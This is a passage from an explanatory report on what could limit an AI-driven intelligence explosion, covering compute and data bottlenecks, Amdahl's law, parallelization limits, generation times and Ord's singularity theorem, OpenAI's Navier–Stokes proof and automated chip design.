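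AI research falls in between, because agents can quickly check whether a change makes training faster, but not whether it makes a model better at long, messy projects. A shortage of data could therefore be one cause of the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues consider more likely in the near term.

Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that better data accounts for most algorithmic progress. They also cite a 2024 study by Ho and others, which suggests that better algorithms mostly help models get more out of the data they already have. If the study is right, data is less likely to become a bottleneck.

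Even if Millidge is right, the effect on an explosion depends on the kind of data. Filtering out poor web pages probably helps only once, but AI could keep designing new training problems. Gundlach and colleagues report that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, although the makers of one newer dataset claim a tenfold gain. Better text therefore seems to have mattered much less than the transformer until 2023. It may matter more now that companies rely so heavily on later stages of training.

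### What companies could measure

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck at Anthropic over the coming year, but Anthropic keeps adding chips, so its experience is weak evidence about research with a fixed supply. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues would also randomise the amount of labour, and suggest using AI agents to keep the cost down. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

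The managers' answers could show whether σ is close to zero, but not much more. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort by 47% if σ is 2.58, by 41% if it is 1 and by 40% if it is 0.83, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. The differences become obvious only when labour grows ten- or a hundredfold. A company could test an increase that large by putting a hundred times as many agents on one project while keeping the project's compute for experiments fixed, but it couldn't hire a hundred times as many people.

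The breakdown of research spending that Cunningham and colleagues want would also help. Epoch AI has a reported figure of $4.1 billion for Anthropic's spending on training models in 2025, but no such breakdown. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research.

Staff surveys could fill some of the gaps. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes asking researchers how much AI speeds up tasks such as coding and designing experiments. Companies could also ask how long experiments that are ready to run wait for chips.

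A company could test whether small experiments are enough by recording, for each improvement in its large training runs, the smallest experiment that had correctly predicted the benefit. If those experiments have been shrinking as a fraction of the full run, automated researchers may be able to keep making progress with a fixed stock of chips. If the fraction has stayed the same, most of them would probably end up waiting for chips.

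## Research work that resists automation

More chips and data won't speed up research work that only people can do. Even a small amount of such work could hold back a company whose agents did everything else almost instantly.

### Amdahl's law

A rule from computer architecture called Amdahl's law shows how severe this effect can be. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific progress. If AI does a fraction f of the work S times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

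1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work 12 times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 7.5, but the other 10 stay the same. The project now takes 17.5 days, so it finishes about 5.7 times as fast. The tenth of the work that AI can't do now takes up more than half of the total time.

If AI can speed up only half of the work in a 100-day project, a twelvefold gain on that half shortens the project to 54 days, making it about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in their own productivity, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Both figures could be right if the twelvefold gain applies to about 52% of the work. But a fourfold gain on 63% of the work would also give a 1.9-fold speedup, so METR's estimate doesn't confirm what staff reported.

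| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if AI is 12 times as fast | Overall gain if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 3.2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 5.7 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 10.8 times | 100 times |

When AI does half of the work, making it faster raises productivity very little compared with giving it more of the work. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* quotes the Georgetown workshop report on a scenario in which AI's growing share of research raises productivity tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. By Amdahl's law, even AI that worked instantly would need to do 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the work to produce those gains.

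Duraisamy acknowledges that this analysis is simplistic. It treats the mix of work as fixed, but if staff spent most of their time reviewing code, a company might decide to review only the riskiest changes. Faster agents can also create more work for people, who have to read what the agents produce.

### Why the last task matters so much

Economists have a more general version of the same idea. In Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, research consists of many tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing too little of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now applies to pairs of tasks instead of researchers and chips, and it is below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a simple formula:

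R = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research output, and each x is how much of one task gets done. When σ is below 1, R cannot exceed the smallest x, however large the others become.

If σ is 0.5, for example, the formula becomes R = 1/(1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ). Suppose ten people each do one of ten essential tasks, and each x is 10. Research output is then 1. If AI takes over nine of the tasks and raises each x to a million, output rises to just under 10. Raising those nine to a billion makes almost no difference. But if AI then takes over the tenth task and raises its x to a million too, output jumps to 100,000, about a 10,000-fold gain.

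This is why the limit can hold through years of automation and then disappear. Aghion and colleagues find that when σ is below 1, automating the production of ideas leads to explosive growth only once AI can do every task. If σ is exactly 1, no single task limits growth, and growth can explode once enough tasks are automated.

American economic history suggests that automating more tasks matters more than improving the machines for tasks already automated. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The figure is rough because they identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic".

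The ten-task example leaves out that the nine people whose tasks AI took over could help with the tenth. If all ten worked on it equally well, they would do 100 units instead of 10, and research output would rise to almost 100. Aghion and colleagues show that a fixed research staff can sustain steady growth in this way, as long as AI keeps taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that an explosion is possible before full automation if the human share of the work shrinks quickly enough. To estimate that speed, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Given the mix of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. With σ at 0.61, each doubling therefore raises the ceiling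 on research output about tenfold.

On Tadepalli's central estimates, better software alone shrinks the human share more than three times as fast as an explosion requires. An explosion also requires AI labour to become cheaper quickly enough. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tasks that resisted automation were the only obstacle in 7%, and slow efficiency gains in 37%.

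The 7% figure is probably too low, because it is based on the assumption that only a task's length makes it difficult. A research director may choose between two projects in ten minutes, and a longer time horizon wouldn't necessarily help AI make that choice. METR's tests also leave out much of the messy work that seems hardest to automate.

Tadepalli's ceiling is also high partly because the whole staff can move to whatever work remains. If 1% of the work still needed people, the ceiling would be more than 100,000 times the original staff's output. That might be plausible for reviewing code, which a thousand people can divide among themselves. It is much less plausible for choosing a company's research direction, which would probably take a thousand people longer than five.

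### Which tasks might resist

Chan and colleagues found no data on which tasks are likely to stay difficult to automate or how much they would slow progress. The tasks suggested as resistant are therefore mostly ones that people see AI do poorly now. But Chan and colleagues also cite a model of linked hardware and software research in which fast enough automation overcomes the bottlenecks these tasks create.

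**Choosing problems** is the most important kind of research work that may resist automation. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Early in 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball argued in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that models often failed completely at generating interesting hypotheses and research agendas.

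AI does better at judging ideas that someone else has proposed. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and others in which language models were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. Claude also did well at choosing the next step in Anthropic's test of wrong turns. Producing a good question seems harder, and even a good question may not be enough. Claude's papers in the shadow evaluations failed even when human researchers supplied the questions.

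Ball doubts that AI needs great insights of its own to transform research, because one brilliant person could use many automated junior researchers to test ideas. That person would be far more productive, but the supply of good ideas would then limit the project, as Amdahl's law predicts.

Ball also expects companies to keep dividing compute between projects through office politics. This seems a weaker reason to expect a lasting bottleneck, because a company could let AI decide, even if the losing teams disliked the result.

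**Judging unclear results** is hard to separate from choosing problems, since a researcher who misreads one experiment will probably choose the wrong next one. AI still fails at some research debugging, but it can also find faults that experts miss. Hindustan Times reports that Karpathy spent months reducing the training time of a small chatbot to just over two hours. The autoresearch agent reduced it to an hour and 39 minutes in a week, partly by finding that the model's attention was poorly focused, which Karpathy had overlooked. But the agent had a score to guide it, and a researcher with a puzzling result often doesn't know what to measure.

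**Long projects** look more like a temporary obstacle. When Ball wrote, models were unreliable at running experiments over several days. They can now handle longer tasks, and Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations that AI will complete months-long projects by mid-2028. Because small failure rates compound over a long project, modest gains in reliability could suddenly make such projects feasible.

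Hindustan Times gives negotiating for data as an example of a job that may stay human for some time. An AI might have to persuade an archive to sell a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. Legal authority and trust may be harder for it to acquire than bargaining skill, and someone would also have to scan the papers. But a task limits progress only if there is no way around it, and a company could do without the archive if its models can learn from synthetic data.

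**Physical work** matters less in AI research than in most fields, because nearly all the research happens on computers. A software-driven explosion uses existing chips, so people would mainly have to keep the data centres running. Physical work matters more for projects that need new measurements of the world. Ball points out that robots may need large amounts of human perception data, which automated AI researchers can't collect.

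Predictions about which jobs are safe from AI have a poor record. Designing algorithms seemed one of the safer jobs until May 2025, when Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to save 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power, according to Hindustan Times. It also found faster methods of matrix multiplication, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The gains are small, but Google's engineers already had strong reasons to look for them.

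### The Navier–Stokes proof

People often argue that humans will always have a role in research because machines can apply known methods but can't make conceptual advances. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a useful test of this argument because the company described in some detail what its staff and its agents each did.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the successful approach to two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that blew up. But their fluids needed an irregular outside force, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The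 AI's main contribution seems to have been achieving a blow-up with a smooth force.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the work as follows:

1. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open ones and some easier problems. Different groups tried to prove or disprove each version of the Navier–Stokes question.
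2. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, a blow-up in a fluid without viscosity or any outside force, in about 50 hours.
3. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems, and gave them the new result.
4. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to pass the best insights between them.
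5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model then took 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort cost millions of dollars.

The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who announced closely related results hours before OpenAI did. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before they released it. The company said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Any hints from people would mean the agents discovered less themselves, so the proof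 would show less about what AI can do. The rumours alone were a useful hint, because they suggested that a famous problem was within reach.

Even so, AI seems able to contribute new mathematical ideas. The agents completed a step that specialists had not managed without AI, and they also solved the viscosity-free problem, which surprised OpenAI's staff. Scientific American reported that some experts might regard the use of an outside force as a loophole, though the proof solves the prize problem as written.

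A narrower version of the argument still stands, because the agents haven't shown that they could have started a research programme like Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's themselves. The two mathematicians developed their approach when most of the field was doing something else, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, calls them the heroes of the story. However, one case isn't enough to show that the agents couldn't have started such a programme.

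Setting a research agenda also differs from solving a problem that someone has already defined. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the Navier–Stokes question in 2000 and stated exactly what would count as an answer. Lean can check a finished proof, so failed attempts do little harm. When a company is deciding whether to spend the next six months on a new model design or on better training data, nobody can write down in advance what a correct answer looks like. The company may never learn what the other choice would have achieved.

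OpenAI's staff made some choices of this kind during the project. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens, more than half of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes. Moving agents to the most promising problem kept that share from growing. But the decision doesn't look very difficult, since the agents had just solved a closely related problem. AI might well have made the same choice if OpenAI had asked it to.

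### How many researchers can work at once

Even if AI could do every research task, a company might not be able to use all the automated researchers it could run. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts by observing that a second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second identical research team may write the same paper as the first, which adds nothing.

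Extra researchers therefore help only if the company can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology", which includes software that coordinates teams of agents. Effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the number of researchers or this technology.

In a simplified version that uses Jones's growth equation,

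growth rate = min(N, P)^λ / A^β

where N is the number of automated researchers a company can run and P is the number it can use productively at once. Jones's original equation has no P. Trammell uses a robot factory to show why it needs one. However many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

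The table shows how Trammell's three cases would work out if λ were 1 and β were 0.72, making r 1.39, and each doubling of software quality doubled N. The numbers are only illustrative. The last two rows apply only if the company can already run more researchers than it can use.

| Growth in P with each doubling of software quality | Change in the pace of progress | Result |
|---|---|---|
| at least 100%, so P keeps up with N | 21% faster | the usual explosion |
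| 74% | 6% faster | a slower explosion |
| 65% | none | steady growth |

The pace of progress rises tenfold after about 12 doublings of software quality in the first row and about 42 in the second. All three rows have the same r, so even a perfect estimate of r couldn't distinguish between them.

Limits on coordination matter most for very large workforces. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million automated researchers. If it could coordinate only 100,000 of them, the other 99.5% would add nothing. A more efficient algorithm that doubled the total to 40 million wouldn't help unless it also made the researchers easier to coordinate.

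Trammell gives two reasons why P is finite. Some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but don't shorten each one. Researchers also need to avoid repeating one another's work and to learn from one another's results. Copies of the same model may be especially prone to repeating one another's work because they share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

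AI also has some advantages over human teams. A new copy can start with everything an earlier one knew, and agents can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. Developers may eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, and each agent could develop better judgement, which would speed up research without more agents. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, but argues that the usual evidence can't show when.

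The Navier–Stokes project shows that about 10,000 agents can work on one problem, but not how many were necessary. OpenAI hasn't reported how long 1,000 agents would have taken. Metz reports in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* that the company's researchers passed key ideas between teams of agents, so people did some of the coordinating.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see how many agents can work on the task before they begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Without a fixed period, the larger groups would get further and run into harder problems, which could look like a failure to work together.

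## How the length of each cycle limits acceleration

A better model can't help a company's automated researchers until it has finished training, however many of them the company can coordinate. The standard growth equation leaves out this wait by treating every improvement as immediately available to researchers. Ord argues that the omission matters most in the fastest scenarios. Growth models without a wait can predict infinite progress by a particular date. If each round of improvement takes time, this can happen only if the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero.

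Ord calls the length of a cycle the *generation time*. It runs from a system's first use in research to the first use of a successor it helped to design, so it can be much longer than the gap between releases. If a company starts a three-month training run every month, it gets a new model every month, but a better model based on the newest model's discoveries about training still takes at least three months to produce.

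### Three kinds of growth

Growth can keep speeding up without ever reaching infinity. In the equations below, A is software quality, t is time in years, and ln is the natural logarithm.

- **Exponential growth** adds the same percentage every year. An example is dA/dt = A, which gives A = e^t.
- **Faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity** adds a rising percentage, but A is still finite on every future date. An example is dA/dt = A(1 + ln A), which gives A = e^(e^t − 1).
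- **Growth with a singularity** reaches infinity at a finite date, so its graph approaches a vertical line. An example is dA/dt = A^1.25, which gives A = (4/(4 − t))^4.

The solutions to the last two equations follow formulas in the roboticist Hans Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). In all three examples, A starts at 1 and initially grows at the same rate.

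| Time | Exponential | Faster, no singularity | Singularity at year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.7 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 years | 7.4 | 595 | 16 |
| 3 years | 20 | 194 million | 256 |
| 3.9 years | 49 | 10²¹ | 2.6 million |
| 4 years | 55 | 2 × 10²³ | infinite |

The curve with the singularity is behind the curve without one for almost all of the four years, and overtakes it only about three minutes before the end. A singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast progress would be before it.

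The two curves differ in how quickly their doublings get shorter. With dA/dt = A^1.25, each doubling takes 84% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years. With dA/dt = A(1 + ln A), the doublings also get shorter, but too slowly for infinitely many to fit into any finite time. A million of them take about 13 years.

Economists usually assume that dA/dt is proportional to a power of A. (Ord calls this power r, but it equals 1 + λ − β, not the ratio λ/β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ > β.) Under this assumption, all growth faster than exponential has a singularity. Moravec was surprised to find that a power only slightly above 1 is enough. In the same units, a power of 1.1 gives a singularity after ten years, and 1.01 gives one after a hundred.

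The middle kind of growth requires a more specific equation, such as one in which each researcher's output rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Ord considers this plausible but unlikely to be exactly right, since slightly more duplicated work would change the result. Without a wait between rounds, the middle kind would be of little more than theoretical interest.

The choice of measure can also create a singularity that means very little. METR's time horizon roughly measures how long a system can work before it fails. If a system's failure rate fell from 1% an hour to zero, its average time between failures would go from 100 hours to infinity, although its reliability would rise by only one percentage point. Ord notes that a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like METR's but might still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience.

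### Ord's Singularity Theorem

Feedback often looks smooth only because its steps are short. If a microphone is 30 metres from a speaker, the sound grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time it takes to cross that distance. Engineers can usually ignore steps that short, but a step in AI research can last for months.

Suppose each round lasts a year and increases software quality, A, by A². Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. In the equivalent continuous equation, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after one year. With yearly rounds, A always stays finite, because each round adds a finite amount and only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period.

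If rounds can get shorter, a singularity becomes possible again. Ord's Singularity Theorem gives the exact condition. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth round and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Then A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

A singularity requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time and together bring unlimited improvement. Since no single round can make A infinite, infinitely many rounds must finish before the date of the singularity, so their lengths must have a finite sum. But improvement can level off even over infinitely many rounds, as in the series of machines whose scores never reached 200. If both conditions hold, A passes every finite level before the total time for all the rounds has elapsed.

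If every round of improvement takes at least a fixed time T_min, a singularity is impossible, because at most t/T_min rounds fit into a period of length t. With a minimum of one month, for example, at most 120 rounds fit into ten years, and 120 finite improvements add up to a finite total, however large each one is.

Larger improvements can't produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they become arbitrarily short, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the sum is about 101 years, and an improvement of only 1/n per round is enough for a singularity. A would still have risen by only about 460 one year before reaching infinity. The first case, despite having no singularity, could produce far more progress within a decade.

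*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reaches a similar result without separate rounds. It adds a fixed deployment delay to the standard growth equation, so that researchers always work with slightly outdated AI. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity for every value of r. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r during each delay. With an r of 1.39 and a delay of three months, software that had improved 1,000-fold would have improved more than 100-billion-fold a year later. Physical limits would presumably constrain this growth, but the delay alone would do little to keep progress manageable.

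Researchers can't tell from growth rates alone which kind of growth is under way. In the example with yearly rounds, the average doubling time falls from a year in the first round to about a month in the fifth, while the generation time never changes. If software improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after and so on, it would be about 310 times better after a year but would never reach a singularity. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless researchers also know the form of the equation.

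In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a longer delay also means that an observer must wait longer to see whether the feedback loop is accelerating or fading. If a company's rounds last six months, the company might need a year or two of data to notice that each generation is contributing more than the last.

### Solomonoff's example with a six-month minimum

Ord illustrates the importance of generation time with an idea from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Suppose AI does all the research needed to double the speed of computer chips, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs on the new chips and thinks twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on:

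2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

By the end of year 4, the chips have doubled in speed infinitely many times.

Suppose that designing, making and installing a new generation of chips takes at least six months, however fast the AI thinks. The first three doublings still take three and a half years in total, and every later doubling takes six months. The table compares both cases with chips that keep doubling in speed every two years.

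| Time | No minimum | Six-month minimum | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3.5 years | 8 times | 8 times | 2 times |
| 4 years | infinite | 16 times | 4 times |
| 6 years | – | 256 times | 8 times |
| 10 years | – | 65,536 times | 32 times |

With a six-month minimum for each cycle, the acceleration stops after three and a half years. Chip speed then grows fourfold a year, which is ordinary exponential growth, though much faster than before. A one-month minimum would also prevent a singularity, but chip speed would eventually grow 4,096-fold a year, so in practice the length of the minimum matters much more than whether there is one.

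Solomonoff's own calculation used costs instead of speed. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and would halve every two years once the AI workforce was as large as the human computer science community. Spending determined how quickly the AI workforce could grow. If the first year's budget could buy an AI workforce as large as the human community at the starting price, the equations reached infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget, they took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years.

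In Solomonoff's equations, cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the time to the singularity, when growth becomes infinite, less than five times as long. However, the equations assume that new machines start work as soon as someone pays for them. If each machine took even a few months to build and install, there would be no singularity at any level of spending.

Solomonoff wrote that infinities like these usually show where equations stop being valid, and he didn't take them literally. He made the more modest forecast that after about 11 years of spending at the middle rate, AI would be able to do at least 100 times as much research as the human computer science community.

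*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) leaves out the time needed to build computers in every version of its model, which is another reason for caution about the model's infinities. In the model, people add to the world's knowledge at a steady pace, and computers add to it in proportion to their power. If computer power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, perhaps because better knowledge leads to both faster computers and more of them, there is a singularity. Moravec calls an even stronger version, in which power rises exponentially with knowledge, "surely too optimistic", since new discoveries often replace old ones instead of adding to them.

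### How long the loops take

AI systems can improve their successors through several loops, which take from seconds to decades to complete. The table combines Ord's examples with estimates from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025).

| What AI improves | Approximate length of one round |
|---|---|
| An agent's tools and instructions | Seconds |
| An existing model, through further training | Much less than three months |
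| A new model, through a full training run | About three months |
| The design of a chip | Weeks before production starts, and about a year to make as many chips as already exist |
| The number of chip factories | Years |
| The basic method of printing chips | Decades |

Davidson and colleagues base their rough estimate of a year for new chips on how quickly Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling. A company could get enough new chips for one large training run sooner if it received a bigger share of production.

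The shortest loops are the least likely to produce unlimited improvement. An agent that rewrites its own tools every few seconds could soon find a much better set, but it would still have the same underlying model. Ord expects such a loop to stop improving quickly unless other parts of the system also improve. Changing tools therefore probably fails the theorem's condition on improvement, and building chips fails its condition on time. Full training runs leave more room for improvement than changing tools and take less time than building chips, so their length probably matters most for a software-driven explosion.

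Epoch AI found in 2025 that the training time of the largest language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, because longer runs let companies use more compute. It expected this trend to end around 2027, when runs would reach about nine months, because a company planning a longer run would do better to wait and start a shorter one with newer chips and algorithms.

The nine-month limit also depends on the pace of progress. In a simple version of the calculation, the most efficient run lasts 1/g years, where g is the combined annual growth rate of software and hardware in natural logarithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chips deliver 1.35 times as much compute per dollar, g is 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months. If software improved ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about one month. Acceleration would therefore give companies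 a strong reason to shorten their runs, which they have so far been lengthening.

### How much retraining would slow an explosion

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much the need to shorten training runs would slow acceleration. Its central guess is that software efficiency has to double about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, the company also has to halve its training time. It can do this by using one further doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

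The delay from retraining is larger if progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings. The same adjustment would lengthen the 17-month example by Chan and colleagues to about 23 months, because the pace in that example doubles after only about 2.6 software doublings.

This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. If full automation arrived suddenly, the first fully automated company might still need 100 days to train an AI system. Forethought tested this case with a simple model in which software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

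| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | 30-day first run | 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly doubles the time an explosion takes if the first training run takes 30 days and triples it if the first run takes 100 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter or companies can make large gains without retraining.

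These results are rough, and Forethought says it has limited confidence in its methods. The model can reach infinity because it retrains AI continuously, with no minimum time per round. With a fixed minimum, the early months might look much the same, but growth would later settle at a steady rate. Halving the compute shortens a training run only if enough of the work can happen in parallel.

A company could avoid much of the delay by further training an existing model. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could improve the same model many times this way, and that more efficient training would also let it reach a given level of ability sooner. But they found no direct evidence on how far either approach can go. Each cycle could take weeks if further training gives large gains several times between full runs, but if the gains soon run out, the company will have to wait for the next full run.

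### Very fast growth without a singularity

Someone could accept Ord's theorem and still be just as worried about an intelligence explosion. Governments would struggle to respond to software that improved 100-fold every year, whether or not the equation describing its growth had a singularity. Laws, elections and court cases have their own generation times, which automating AI research would not necessarily shorten. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that new challenges would arrive much faster than human institutions can handle, leaving too little time for long deliberation or trial and error.

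Solomonoff raised the same problem in 1985. The previous century had brought relativity, aeroplanes, fission power, lasers and digital computers, each of which might take a person years to understand. A research community 100 times as large might introduce that many changes in one year. Solomonoff hoped that intelligent machines could explain new technologies and predict their effects, but doubted that people would always use the predictions wisely.

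Faster AI would help with some defences more than others. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. A minimum generation time for AI models would give vaccine makers more time, but several months might not be enough to build a factory.

Ord accepts this point and says that the result does not make recursive self-improvement safe. Even a permanent tenfold speedup, with no further acceleration, could be dangerous. Ord finds an explosion in stages quite plausible. Progress would start out exponential at the pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work, generation times would fall and growth would become faster than exponential. Once generation times could fall no further, progress would become exponential again, at a much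 higher rate, and eventually level off as the software approached its limits.

Suppose each round makes software 50% better and the generation time falls from a year to a month. Annual growth would rise from 1.5-fold to about 130-fold and stay there until the gains per round began to shrink. If the generation time could fall only to six months, annual growth would never exceed 2.25-fold. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later training by trial and reward. Those figures would indicate earlier than growth rates alone how fast progress could become.

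## Automated design and manufacture of chips

AI also helps people design new chips, which could run more automated researchers and more experiments. This might revive progress that a shortage of compute had slowed. However, each round of this feedback loop is slow, because a new AI chip usually takes two to three years to get from the first plans to a data centre. AI can shorten the design work much more easily than the manufacturing.

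### From first plans to a data centre

Chip design starts with the architecture, which sets how many arithmetic units and how much memory the chip will have, and how data will move between them. Simulators have long predicted how fast a proposed design would run, but people have chosen which designs to simulate. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that automated search could evaluate thousands of designs in weeks, while a human team needs months or years.

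Architects have to design chips for the AI models that people will be running years later, and faster exploration would also reduce this guesswork. The paper argues that predicting what those models will need is getting easier, because a leading model now takes many months to train, which makes its needs more stable. This would no longer hold in an intelligence explosion, when models might change several times while one chip was being manufactured.

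Engineers then describe the circuits in a hardware language such as Verilog. Synthesis programs have translated these descriptions into logic gates since about 1990, and language models can now write the descriptions. Verification, which overlaps with this stage, means checking that the circuit does what it should before it is made. Simulation and formal proof have long been partly automatic, but engineers still write most of the tests and track down the bugs. Mistakes are expensive because fixing one after manufacture can mean making the chip again. In a 2024 industry survey for Siemens, only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first version of the silicon.

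The next stage is layout, which turns the gates into a physical plan. Software already does most of it. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical process in which a commercial program takes over once the chip's largest blocks, called macros, are in position. The program lays out the power supply, places the small standard cells, distributes the clock signal and routes the wires. Positioning the macros has needed more human attention.

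An advanced chip then spends three or four months in a factory, where machines print and etch dozens of layers onto a disc of silicon. Robots already carry the discs from machine to machine, so AI has little human labour left to replace. AI can help find defects and tune the machines, which increases the number of working chips but doesn't make the chemistry much faster. Finally, workers and machines package the chips with memory, test them and install them in servers.

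The table gives rough lengths for each stage and two hypothetical cases. Real projects vary a lot, and their stages overlap.

| Stage | Months now | AI halves design time | AI makes design instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Logic design and verification | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Layout | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Fabrication | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Packaging, testing and installation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **33** | **21** | **9** |

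Halving the design time makes the whole cycle about 1.6 times as fast. Instant design makes it 3.7 times as fast, but even with unlimited automated designers, each new chip would take nine months to be ready for use.

### How AlphaChip places blocks

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known and most disputed attempt to automate part of chip design with machine learning. It decides where to put macros, such as memory arrays and processor cores. Bad positions lead to longer wires, which waste power and slow the chip. A design can have hundreds of macros, so no program can check every arrangement.

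AlphaChip learns by trial and reward:

1. The program divides the chip's area into a grid.
2. An AI agent places the macros on the grid one at a time.
3. Another program places clusters of standard cells around them.
4. The system calculates a cost from the length of the wires, how tightly packed the parts are (density) and how many wires compete for the same space (congestion).
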